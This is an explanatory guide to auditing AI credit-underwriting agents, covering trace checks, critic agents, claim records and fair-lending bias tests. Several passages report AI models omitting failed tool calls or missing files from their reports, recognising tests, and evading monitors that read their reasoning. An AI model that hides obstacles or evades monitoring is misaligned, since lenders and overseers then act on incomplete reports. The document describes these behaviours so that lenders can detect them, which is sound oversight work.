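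Two experiments in insurance underwriting, where staff decide whether to insure a business and on what terms, used similar rules. In *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, Roy and Singh (2026) required every output to contain a recommendation, supporting facts with their sources, and a list of unresolved issues. The format had no field that could commit the insurer to a policy. In *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026) sent an application to a person whenever their software couldn't parse the model's response. Rules like these check the format of an output, so a false fact with a correctly formatted citation would still pass.

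### Omissions

When a memo omits something, there is no sentence to check, so the lender can compare each memo against a list of what every memo must cover, such as liens, guarantees, customer concentration and missing documents. A keyword search is not enough, because the bakery memo's false sentence also contains the word "liens". The program should look for a finding on each item and the completed step that supports it.

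The check can also work from the trace to the memo. The memo should include every failed call, empty result and missing file in the trace, unless a later successful step resolved it. The bakery's timeout was never resolved, and the memo omits it.

Newer models don't necessarily report obstacles to their work more reliably. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. On most other alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour, the new models scored about the same as the old one.

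A lender could add its own instruction, such as requiring the agent to end each memo with a list of every failed search and every document it could not open. An instruction reduces omissions but doesn't eliminate them, so the lender still needs to compare the memo with the trace.

The lender should also deliberately break its own tools and check whether the agent discloses the failure in its memo. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a test called "Broken Search Tool" under deceptive interactions with users. For a credit agent, the lender could make the lien search time out in some test files and count how many memos mention it. These files should look like ordinary work, because the agent may recognise a test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the models' safety report, highlights OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor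 of recognising when it was being tested. It was also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, which is another reason to base trace checks on tool calls and results.

### How errors compound

If an agent gets each of five steps right 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, it gets all five right with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

With ten steps, the figure is 60%, and with twenty it is 36%.

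Real steps are not independent. A blurred scan can cause errors in several figures at once, and an agent that opens the wrong borrower's file in step 1 will get almost everything after it wrong. If each step is right 95% of the time, the chance that all five are right could be anywhere from 75%, when no two errors fall in the same memo, to 95%, when all five steps always fail together. Luo and colleagues saw errors cluster in this way in Codex's investment memos.

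The exact calculation multiplies conditional probabilities:

*P*(all right) = *P*(step 1 right) × *P*(step 2 right | step 1 right) × …

To predict how many memos will be error-free, a lender should therefore measure how often each step is correct when the earlier steps were correct. Testing each step separately on random inputs could make the prediction wrong.

If a check after each step caught and corrected four out of five errors, each step would be right 99% of the time instead of 95%, and the chance of getting five independent steps right would rise from 77% to 95%.

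### Locating the step that went wrong

A wrong sentence in the memo often comes from an earlier step, so fixing the last step may not help. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) looks for the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned a failure into a success. Its benchmark contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, with human labels for the agent and step at fault. The best automatic method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%.

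*AgentHallu* (2026) applies the same idea to hallucinations. It has 693 agent runs from seven frameworks and five subject areas. Human annotators marked whether each run contained a hallucination, which step was responsible, and why. The best of 13 models found the responsible step in 41.1% of cases. Hallucinations in tool use were the hardest to locate, at 11.6%. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now more than a year old, so current models may well do better.

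Neither benchmark uses loan files, but the low scores are a good reason to use fixed rules wherever possible. A program can find a timeout in a log without any judgment. When the cause is less obvious, the lender can correct the suspected step and rerun the rest. If the bakery's agent receives a real search result in step 3 and then reports it properly, the failed search was probably the cause. Repeating the rerun a few times helps, because the agent's output varies even without a correction.

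### Adding a critic agent

A second agent can also challenge the first one's work before a person sees it. The closest controlled test to credit work is Roy and Singh's experiment on 500 commercial insurance cases from an expert-checked collection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as both agents. The first agent read the documents and drafted a recommendation. Roy and Singh prompted the second agent to act as a skeptical internal reviewer, check every stated fact against the submission, look for guideline violations, and try at least one hypothetical scenario. The first agent then revised its draft once. In the proposed workflow, a human underwriter makes the final decision.

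| Measure | Agent alone | Agent with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that matched the experts' | 92% | 96% |
| Cases with hallucinated content | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Risky cases wrongly recommended for cover | 18 | 5 |
| Planted contradictions noticed | 13 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Median processing time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Model cost per case | $0.29 | $0.55 |

The critic helped most with complex cases, raising accuracy from 85% to 93%, compared with 98% to 99% on simple ones. One restaurant stated in its application that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar. The first agent recommended standard rates, and the critic detected the conflict. A critic with the bakery's file might similarly detect that one customer accounts for 38% of sales.

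It might not catch the lien error, though. The critic in this experiment received the draft, the first agent's reasoning and the submission. A critic for the bakery memo would also need the tool log, because the agent's notes don't indicate that the search timed out.

Overall, the critic caught 87% of genuine problems, and 12% of its flags were wrong. The paper calls the 12% a false positive rate but describes it as a share of flags, so precision is 88%. Both agents failed to recognise that a daycare centre on one property should have triggered a special rule. Like any LLM judge, the critic may be biased or make the same mistakes as the agent it checks, especially when one model plays both roles.

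The experiment also doesn't show that the adversarial role caused the improvement, because it didn't test whether the first agent could do as well by rereading its own draft with the same extra computing time. The hallucination figures are also a little odd, because 11.3% of 500 cases is 56.5. With the critic, reviewers found no hallucination serious enough to affect a decision, but zero in 500 is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%.

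All the cases were curated and followed one insurer's guidelines. Roy and Singh treat their results as an upper bound on performance in production, where documents are messier.

A critic's measured false alarm rate can also be misleading if some of the examples labeled correct contain errors. In *Pramāṇa*, Kadaboina (2026) had three Anthropic models review short computer programs and took the majority verdict. The models flagged 5% of the supposedly correct programs in one collection and 42% in another. Some of the flagged programs had real defects that the standard tests had missed, although the way the prompts were chosen may also explain part of the gap. A lender that tests its critic on old, approved memos could similarly count correctly flagged errors as false alarms.

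### Small-business applications with missing facts

Richardson and colleagues tested whether an agent stops when it lacks a decisive fact. They used an LLM to write a 143-page underwriting guidebook and generated 635 applications for business owner policies, which are insurance packages for small firms, with five applications for each of 127 types of business. Human reviewers checked the expected answers. The agent had to accept each application, reject it or refer it to a person.

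Some applications required a calculation. For example, the guidebook allowed grocery operations only below 5,000 square feet, and one applicant used half of a 14,000-square-foot building for groceries. Others left out a fact that the system could find in simulated outside records. A third group left out a fact that the system could not find anywhere, and the right answer was to refer those applications.

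The researchers compared a single prompt, a prompt with retrieved guidebook passages, and a pipeline of three agents. In the pipeline, one agent makes the initial decision or passes on unclear cases, another works out what is missing and searches for it, and another checks reasoning that takes several steps. These are the results with GPT-5.2:

| Type of application | Single prompt | With retrieval | Three agents |
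|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all the rules | 96.9% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Breaks one stated rule | 84.3% | 83.5% | 81.9% |
| Needs several steps of reasoning | 70.1% | 66.1% | 78.0% |
| Missing fact, available elsewhere | 80.3% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| Missing fact, not available | 56.7% | 53.5% | 84.3% |
| All applications | 77.6% | 76.9% | 86.5% |

The three-agent pipeline improved overall accuracy, but retrieval alone did not. The pipeline also worked with the small GPT-4o mini model, which scored 85.1%, higher than GPT-5.2 with a single prompt. The largest gain was on applications whose missing fact was unavailable, the closest equivalent to the bakery's failed lien search. The pipeline still gave the wrong answer on 20 of those 127 applications. It averaged 4.7 seconds per application, compared with 1.6 for the single prompt.

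The mix of correct answers makes the test easier than it looks. Only 127 of the 635 applications should be accepted, exactly the number that plainly meet all the rules, so apparently no application with a missing fact or a multi-step calculation should be accepted. A system that accepted those 127 and rejected the rest would score 74%, close to the single prompt's 77.6%. This pattern may also explain how the single prompt got 80.3% on applications whose missing facts were in outside records that it could not search. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent can piece together scattered facts and correctly approve a sound business.

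Because the pipeline has access to those outside records, it is also hard to tell how much of its benefit comes from its structure rather than the extra information. The applications and rules are synthetic, which makes them tidier than in real lending, where the tax return may contradict the accounts and the policy may be ambiguous. The study is useful for comparing ways to organise the work, but a lender can't use it to predict an error rate.

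### Attaching a record to each claim

A trace can have hundreds of entries, and each vendor may store it differently. Pramana, a format proposed by Kadaboina, attaches a standard record to each claim so that another program can check the claim later. The name is a term from classical Indian philosophy for the means of valid knowledge. Pramana has four types of claim, shown here with examples from the bakery's loan.

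| Type | Example | How a program checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Revenue was $2.4 million in 2025 | Fetches the record and compares the value |
| Citation | The policy minimum for coverage is 1.25 | Fetches the policy and looks for the quoted text |
| Inference | The loan meets the coverage policy | Applies the named rule to the stated facts again |
| Analogy | The bakery resembles an earlier borrower | Recalculates the similarity |

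The check returns a verdict of verified, rejected or unverifiable. The record identifies the source, the time and the agent that made the claim. It also stores a hash of the source, a short code calculated from its contents. If somebody edits the credit policy after the decision, its new hash won't match the stored one.

An auditor who repeats the check of a measurement or citation on the same source will get the same verdict. Repeating the check of an inference or analogy also gives the same verdict if the method is a fixed rule, but it may not if the method is a vendor's LLM, even with the model's randomness set to zero. The auditor can still see the LLM's original input and answer, and compare that answer with a new one.

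The bakery's lien claim would be unverifiable because there is no search result to fetch. But suppose the agent then repeats the search under the bakery's trading name instead of its legal name. The register returns no liens, the record matches that result, and the claim passes. A lien under the legal name would be missed, even though the record is complete and every check succeeded.

The source can also be false, as when an owner inflates the figures in the accounts, or the rule can be a poor one. In Kadaboina's insurance example, an applicant qualifies for a certain price with a debt-to-income ratio below 0.40, a credit score of at least 700 and no claims in three years. Repeating the check can show that the agent applied this rule correctly, but not that the rule is fair or predicts losses. If the agent records no similarity score for an analogy, the claim counts as verified as long as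 the calculation runs, however poor the match.

The evidence for Pramana so far concerns whether it follows its own rules. An automated check of 38,563 possible states found no violations of them, including the rule that a claim must be verified before a user sees it. The insurance example used stand-ins for the real data sources, and the paper reports no trial at a bank or insurer. Pramana's records could help a lender with its record-keeping duties, but they cover only the claims an agent makes. If the bakery memo had left out liens, Pramana would have had no claim about them to verify, and the lender would have had to find the omission by checking the memo against its list of required contents or by noticing the failed search in the trace.

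## Testing credit outputs for bias

A lender has to compare outputs to learn whether the agent would have written a harsher bakery memo for an owner with a different name. Verifying every claim in the memo and rerunning the lien search would not show this. The lender can submit the same application twice with one detail changed, or compare the decisions that real applicants from different groups received.

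### The paired application test

The tester takes a set of applications, preferably real ones, and makes two versions of each. The versions are identical except for one signal of group membership, such as a name, a city or a neighbourhood. The agent processes each version in a separate session, so the first answer can't influence the second. These are invented results for 1,000 pairs:

| | White version approved | White version denied |
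|---|---|---|
| Minority version approved | 610 | 50 |
| Minority version denied | 90 | 250 |

The agent denied 34% of the minority versions and 30% of the White versions, a gap of four percentage points. If the signal had no effect, random variation alone would explain the 140 pairs with different decisions, and about half would go each way. McNemar's test measures how uneven the split is:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

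Here *b* is the number of pairs denied only in the minority version and *c* is the number denied only in the White version. With *b* = 90 and *c* = 50, χ² is 40² ÷ 140 = 11.4. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in about 5% of tests, and a value of 11.4 or more in fewer than 0.1%. The gap is very probably real, although its true size could plausibly be from 1.7 to 6.3 points.

The same four-point gap would be weak evidence of bias if the agent's decisions were erratic. If 490 pairs favored one group and 450 the other, χ² would be only 1.7. The tester should also submit some applications twice, unchanged, and count how often the decision differs. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) covered 11 models and found that changing a demographic detail altered 2.2% of decisions on average, less than the 5% the researchers treated as noise.

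Testing many groups produces false alarms. A lender that made 36 comparisons at the 5% level would expect about two statistically significant gaps even if the agent were unbiased. Researchers usually apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results they report as significant.

A badly built test can also create an apparent gap between groups. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) describe an example from their own work in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. When they reworded the instructions in a hiring test, candidates with Black names appeared to lose about a third of a point on a five-point scale, but their schedule had given those names weaker applications. Once both groups had the same mix of applications, the effect almost disappeared.

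A well-built paired test shows that the changed detail caused the changed decisions. When that detail is a name, the test can't show whether race or social class was responsible, because a name may suggest both. It also can't detect a problem with anything the two versions share. Suppose an agent marks down every applicant who recently changed jobs, and this rule excludes more applicants from one group than another without predicting default. The agent would mark down both versions of each application equally, so the test would find no gap. This kind of disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group more than another, shows up only in the outcomes of real applicants.

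### Comparing real outcomes

The simplest comparison is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. If a lender approves 45% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants, the ratio is 0.75.

When lenders approve most applicants, the adverse impact ratio can make a large difference in denial rates look small. Agarwal and colleagues cite 2023 figures from the public records that US lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). For conventional home-purchase loans secured by a first mortgage, lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants. Counting every application that lenders did not deny as approved gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.89, but Black applicants were nearly three times as likely to be denied. A lender should therefore compare denial rates as well as calculate the ratio.

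Neither figure shows whether the groups differed in creditworthiness. Analysts therefore compare applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and debts, usually by regression. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* reports that these factors explain most of the racial disparity in mortgage denials, leaving a gap of one to two percentage points. Risk factors missing from the data explain at least part of that gap. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* finds that minority and otherwise identical White borrowers have unequal access to loans, even with the same loan officer, but face almost no difference in cost. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access and slightly larger gaps in cost.

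Adding controls does not always improve the comparison. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that if a model does not use race, an analyst who controls for all of its inputs will always find that race has no effect. This holds even if the model consistently misjudges one group's risk.

Another approach is to compare default rates. If one group's borrowers default less often, the lender may have held them to a higher standard. But the rates can differ even when the standard is the same. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10%. In one group, 900 approved borrowers have a 2% risk and 100 have an 8% risk, so about 2.6% default. In another, 500 have a 2% risk and 500 have an 8% risk, so about 5% default. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. A group's default rate averages over all its approved borrowers,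 but unequal treatment would show up among those at the cut-off.

Coots and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing the returns on loans to each group, which should be about equal if the lender prices risk correctly. They studied 79,251 three-year personal loans made through a US online platform in 2019 and had every variable its underwriting model used. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, while those to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned 8.3% to 8.8%. Loans to women returned 9.1%, compared with 8.3% for men. So Black borrowers and men paid relatively little for their level of risk, and women paid relatively more.

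The platform's model used neither race nor sex. The researchers could not see its risk scores, so they built their own model from the same variables. Their model underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default and overestimated women's. They also tested other explanations for the platform's lower returns on loans to Black and male borrowers. The platform had set higher profit targets for these groups, so it had not accepted the lower returns on purpose. A simulation suggested that borrowers' shopping around for better offers was not the cause either.

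This result does not show that the platform's approvals were fair. The researchers note that a lender could turn away minority applicants at random, price the remaining loans correctly, and pass the profit test. A lender could also have a low adverse impact ratio for Black applicants while undercharging those it approved, so two sound tests can give opposite results.

All these comparisons require the applicants' race, which US lenders may not collect for personal loans, according to Coots and colleagues. The platform estimated it from surnames and addresses by a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG):

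*P*(race | surname, place) ∝ *P*(race | surname) × *P*(place | race)

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and a Black American is three times as likely as a White American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The estimated probability is then 75% that the applicant is Black and 25% that the applicant is White. An analyst can count the application as three quarters of a Black application, or assign the applicant to the more likely group. Coots and colleagues got similar results with both methods. They warn that using such estimates may substantially understate racial disparities, because assigning some applicants to the wrong group makes the groups look more alike.

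### Denials and reasons in minority neighbourhoods

In their mortgage study, Agarwal and colleagues applied the paired test to reasons as well as decisions. They started with home-purchase applications from 2023 that lenders in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas had denied. Each came from a census tract, a small statistical area, where at least half the residents were Black or Hispanic or at least 30% were Asian. They paired each application with a version that placed it in a mostly White tract with a similar income level. They tested 8,373 pairs on four models with four prompts, which produced 267,936 evaluations.

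The baseline prompt said nothing about bias. The table gives each model's results across 15 combinations of state and group.

| Model | Average denial gap | Combinations with significantly more denials | Combinations with significantly more reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 points | 15 | 14 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 points | 13 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 points | 11 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 points | 2 | 12 |

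The largest gap in denial rates was 20.6 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 34.0% of the same applications when the neighbourhood was mostly White.

To compare reasons, the researchers used only pairs in which the model had denied both versions. The models chose from nine standard reason codes. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral for 39.7% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions in New York and 25.4% of the White versions, although the loan-to-value ratio was the same. Qwen2.5-7B called 78.1% of the Black-neighbourhood versions in Illinois incomplete, compared with 66.7% of the White versions, which had the same fields. Mistral-7B gave "other" as a reason for 51.3% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions in New York and 7.7% of the White versions. "Other" is the least useful reason for applicants, who learn nothing from it about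 what to fix or dispute.

The models did not get these extra reasons from the lenders. The researchers measured the overlap between each model's codes and the real lender's by dividing the number of codes in both lists by the number in at least one. The average overlap was only 0.21 to 0.40. Under the baseline prompt, it was never higher for the minority version of the application, even though that was the version the lender had seen.

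There is good reason to doubt that a bank's agent would show gaps this large. The researchers used small models and left credit scores, savings and employment history out of the prompts. The prompts also gave the neighbourhood's minority share as a percentage, which a lender could leave out. The researchers call this figure a proxy, but it is so close to stating race that a model doesn't have to infer anything. The two neighbourhoods' incomes could also differ slightly, which might account for a little of the gap.

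The study is also limited because its sample includes only applications that a lender had denied. It therefore covers weak or borderline applicants and provides little evidence about strong ones. Other research suggests that gaps are larger for riskier applicants, so the average gap across all applicants would probably be smaller. However, denied applications are the right sample for studying denial reasons.

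### Stated race, names and neighbourhoods

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, tested an older generation of models. They took 1,000 real mortgage applications and gave each one three credit scores and two stated races, making 6,000 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for identical White ones and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Listing an applicant as Black reduced approval recommendations about as much as lowering the credit score by 120 points. At low credit scores, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points. Seven other models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also suggested higher rates for Black applicants.

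The gaps shrank when the researchers signalled race indirectly. With names that most people perceive as Black or White, they fell to 1.3 points for approval and 0.10 points for interest rates. When the researchers instead varied the city, using those with the highest and lowest shares of Black residents in each state, the interest rate gap was 0.06 points and the approval gap was not statistically significant.

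Cook and Kazinnik (2024), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, found the same pattern in five open models and 197 simulated mortgage applications. With full financial details, the models charged Black applicants 0.05 to 0.32 points more when the prompt stated race. When the only clue was the applicant's university, either Howard or Brigham Young, the gap was 0.01 to 0.16 points. (Nearly all Brigham Young students belong to one church, so that comparison varies religion as well as race.)

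Test results also depend on how much applicant information the prompt includes. With only race and a credit score in the prompt, Command R, one of the five models, offered Black applicants rates 0.97 points lower on average. With a full profile, its rates for them were 0.23 points higher. A lender that tested only the shorter prompt would have been wrong about which group the model favoured.

By contrast, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* found almost no racial gap in decisions. Google's Gemma-3-12B judged 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that included credit scores and differed only in the applicant's name. The model reached different decisions in 22 pairs, approving only the White-name version in 12 and only the Black-name version in 10, a split consistent with chance.

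Llama-3.1-8B also treated the two sets of names alike in that study, yet it had the largest neighbourhood gaps in the study by Agarwal and colleagues, so the choice of model can't explain the difference. More likely causes are the stronger signal, the missing credit scores and the weaker applicants. A lender can't assume that a model that passes a name test will ignore neighbourhoods.

A model can also represent race internally even when its decisions are equal. In the Gemma test, researchers averaged the difference between the model's activations for Black-name and White-name applications. Adding a magnified copy of that difference midway through the model turned nearly all of 32 White-name approvals into denials. Shifting the activations for denied Black-name applications in the opposite direction produced few approvals. Nothing magnifies the difference this way in ordinary use, so the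 experiment does not show that the model's decisions are unfair. But in further experiments, modest changes to instructions or training could produce unequal decisions, so a lender should repeat its paired test after every such change.

### Tests on 2026 models

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five current models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models rated, approved or ranked applications for jobs, credit and urgent medical care that differed in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction. For credit, applicants with Black names received ratings 0.045 points higher on a five-point scale, which was not significant after correction.

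This is reassuring, but the credit tests used only 12 base applications, each with 40 pairs of names, so they covered few kinds of borrower. Names were the only signal of an applicant's demographic group. The credit ranking test could not rule out a disadvantage as large as one an earlier study found in decisions about charitable aid.

The models were also asked what each request was for. They described 89% of the requests as tests of fairness or bias when they had compared identical applications side by side, and 0% when they had seen a single application. A multiple-choice version of the question produced much higher figures, partly because it listed a fairness test among the answers. A lender should still avoid side-by-side comparisons of identical files, because the models ranked every such set of applications equally, even when the only difference was a hobby.

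Being first in the list helped an applicant about as much as any demographic signal. If a lender's agent ranks applications, the lender should shuffle their order and check whether the ranking changes.

| Study | Models | Signal | Disadvantage found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Stated race | 8.5 points fewer approvals |
| Bowen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Name | 1.3 points fewer approvals |
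| Cook and Kazinnik | Five open models from 2024 | Stated race, full profile | Interest 0.05 to 0.32 points higher |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Four small open models | Neighbourhood's minority share and income | 0.6 to 12.0 points more denials |
| *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* | Gemma-3-12B | Name | None significant |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five models from 2026 | Name | None significant |

The newer models may be fairer, but the table can't confirm it, because none of the studies in it tested them with a stated race or a neighbourhood. A lender using a 2026 model would learn more from running the neighbourhood test on its own applications than from another test of names.

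### Bias in findings and wording

Many agents only extract facts and draft text, but a biased finding can still influence the credit officer who makes the lending decision. Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MortarBench*, added deposits to bank statements and asked seven models which ones could be of foreign origin. The deposits' descriptions differed only in the sender's name. The models flagged 15.7% of deposits from people with English names and 74.0% of those from people with non-English names.

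Part of that difference came from the writing system. The models flagged Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names 92.4% of the time in their original scripts, but US bank statements would normally print them in the Latin alphabet. In that form, the models flagged 52.9%, still more than three times the rate for English names. GPT-5.5 flagged none of the names in Latin letters, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged all the Arabic, Hindi and Chinese ones. The models were asked which deposits *could* be foreign, which invites a low threshold for flagging, but a loan officer might well ask it that way. An applicant whose relatives have Chinese names might then have to document ordinary gifts that another applicant would not.

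Toles and colleagues had the models rate their confidence in each flagged transaction from 1 to 5 and dropped everything below 5. This narrowed the gap between English and non-English personal names from 58.3 to 33.1 points. For GPT-5.5 the gap fell to zero, but only because the model stopped flagging any of the personal names. On the benchmark's other questions about lists of transactions, the same threshold raised the share of GPT-5.5's answers that missed at least one relevant transaction from 1.3% to 7.7%. A lender that adopts such a threshold should check that the model still flags relevant deposits.

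The paired test also works for memos. A lender could give the agent the bakery's file under several owners' names, generate a few memos for each, and compare them.

| What to compare | How |
|---|---|
| Tone | An LLM judge or a credit officer scores each memo after a program has masked the names |
| Risk words | Count words such as "concern", "weak" and "volatile" per 100 words |
| Strengths | List the strengths in the file and record which ones each memo mentions |
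| Risks | Do the same for the file's risks |

Masking the names matters because the judge could otherwise add its own bias. Word counts are easy to automate but crude, since they count "concerns" as a risk word even in "no concerns". The lists are more reliable because they show omissions. If one memo says that the bakery's revenue rose 9% and the other leaves it out, a reviewer can see the difference without judging the tone of either memo.

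The lender can apply McNemar's test to each item on the lists. Suppose it generates memos for 200 files, and the agent mentions dependence on a single customer only in the minority version of 24 files and only in the White version of 9. Then χ² is (24 − 9)² ÷ (24 + 9) = 6.8, and a difference this large is unlikely to be chance if the lender tested only that item. Two memos on the same file will differ even when the name stays the same, so the lender also needs repeated memos under one name to measure how much of the variation is random.

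The files should cover different businesses and loan purposes. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Across 300,000 responses, the models' preferences between names depended heavily on the sentence. An agent could likewise show bias when writing about building contractors but not when writing about bakeries.

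### Remedies and their measured effects

#### Removing fields

An agent can't react to a signal it isn't given. Bowen and colleagues demonstrated this with 1,000 approved mortgages with real credit scores. After they accounted for credit risk, GPT-4 Turbo's suggested interest rates showed no racial gap when the prompt omitted race, but were substantially higher for Black borrowers when the prompt stated it.

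An agent needs some identifying details, however. It can't search for liens against the bakery without the legal name. A lender could have one component run the searches and another draft the memo from a copy of the file that replaces the name with "the borrower". The lender would also have to remove names from email addresses and bank transaction descriptions, where they are easy to miss.

Removing fields such as sex won't correct a model that misjudges a group's risk. The online platform's underwriting model did not use sex, yet women still paid more relative to their risk. When Coots and colleagues added estimated race and sex to their own model, its predictions matched default rates in every group. Under that model, approvals would have risen by 1.5 percentage points for women and fallen by 3 points for Black applicants. The researchers present this only as an illustration because they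 consider it unlawful to use those traits in underwriting.

#### Changing the prompt

Telling a model to be fair is easy, but the results are inconsistent. The table shows the average gap with and without such an instruction.

| Added instruction | Model and outcome | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use no bias | GPT-4 Turbo, approvals | 8.5 points | About 0 |
| Use no bias | GPT-4 Turbo, interest rate | 0.35 points | 0.14 points |
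| Ignore the neighbourhood | Llama-3.1-8B, denials | 12.0 points | 5.6 points |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | Llama-Open-Finance-8B, denials | 8.8 points | 8.2 points |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | Qwen2.5-7B, denials | 4.1 points | 4.6 points |
| Act as a fair lending examiner | Llama-3.1-8B, denials | 12.0 points | 14.1 points |
| Act as a fair lending examiner | Qwen2.5-7B, denials | 4.1 points | 3.8 points |
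| Be fair and follow the law | Qwen2.5-7B, denials | 4.1 points | 6.8 points |

The GPT-4 Turbo results come from Bowen and colleagues, and the others come from Agarwal and colleagues. Prompt wording affects the results even for a single model. When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to comply with fair lending laws, instead of telling it to use no bias, the approval gap shrank by about 70% and the interest gap by only 30%.

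GPT-4 Turbo may have responded better because it was a more capable model and the prompt stated race openly, which made it obvious what to ignore. The chat format may also have contributed to the difference. Agarwal and colleagues used the same format for all their prompts, although three of the models had been trained on a different one, and they acknowledge that this could have weakened the instructions.

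The instructions also changed the stated reasons. When the prompt asked for fair and lawful decisions, "other" appeared significantly more often for the minority version in 35 of 60 combinations across the four models, up from 20. Under that prompt, Qwen2.5-7B gave applicants from Black neighbourhoods in Illinois fewer reasons than their White counterparts, but cited "other" in 68.1% of their denials, compared with 41.7% for the White counterparts, so a lender that only counted reasons might have concluded that the instruction had worked.

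#### Altering internal representations

Cook and Kazinnik argue that prompts may only mask bias rather than remove it, so they changed the models' activations instead. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the words "Black" and "white", and recorded how the activations differed. They used these differences to calculate a control vector, a list of numbers that represents race inside the model. While the model judged an application, they added a scaled copy of this vector to the model's activations or subtracted it from them.

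The interest gap fell by about a third on average. Results ranged from no improvement to a reduction of about 70%, such as the drop from 0.32 to 0.10 points for Llama 3.1 70B. In one test with Mistral, the average gap shrank but the number of applicants with unequal rates rose from 58 to 72.

These figures probably overstate the method's effect, because the researchers chose the strength of the adjustment using the same 197 applications they used to measure its effect. A more basic problem is that the adjustment applies to only one group's applications, so a lender would have to know each applicant's race and deliberately run a different version of the model for some of them. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which rules out most vendors' models.

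#### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender can build several versions of a model or agent, instead of repairing one, and choose the version with the smallest disparity among those that are accurate enough. For a credit-scoring model, the versions might use different variables or training settings. For an agent, they might combine different language models, prompts and input fields.

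Some evidence suggests that lenders could reduce disparities by choosing a different model. The four models that Agarwal and colleagues tested are similar in size, yet their average denial gaps ranged from 0.6 to 12.0 points. In the study of the online platform, the models with and without race and sex ranked borrowers by risk almost equally well (AUROCs of 0.667 and 0.665) but would have approved noticeably different shares of some groups. Neither comparison was a search for a model with less disparity, so they don't show how much disparity such a search would remove.

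The more versions a lender tries, the more likely it is that the best result is due to chance. Suppose 50 versions all have a true gap of four points, and the lender tests each on a separate set of 1,000 pairs like those in the first example. The best version would appear to have a gap of only about 1.3 points. The lender should therefore retest the version it chooses on new applications.

It also has to decide which disparities to measure. A search based on denial rates alone would have selected Mistral-7B, the model that gave applicants from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York almost one extra reason per denial.

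## Checking the reasons given for a loan denial

Suppose a lender refuses a personal loan, and its notice gives the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as the reason. The ratio, monthly debt payments divided by monthly income, is 46%. A checker can recalculate it from the loan file and confirm the figure. But the lender may have approved other people with the same ratio and refused this applicant because their credit history was only two years long. The ratio in the notice would then be accurate, but it wouldn't be the reason for the refusal. The applicant might spend a year paying down debt and be refused again.

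The loan file can't settle this, because the notice makes a claim about the decision. The checker needs evidence of what drove it.

### What US law asks of the notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to reasons when a lender refuses credit, and Regulation B (12 CFR 1002.9) sets the detailed rules. For consumer credit, the lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Section 1002.9(b) requires the lender to give the specific, principal reasons for the denial. The lender cannot say only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

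The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the regulation, explains it in an official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even one that would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car. It doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The regulation doesn't set a fixed number of reasons, but giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

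Under the interpretation, a lender also cannot give "incomplete application" as a reason when it had enough data to decide. The Illinois results from Agarwal and colleagues suggest that language models may well misuse that reason.

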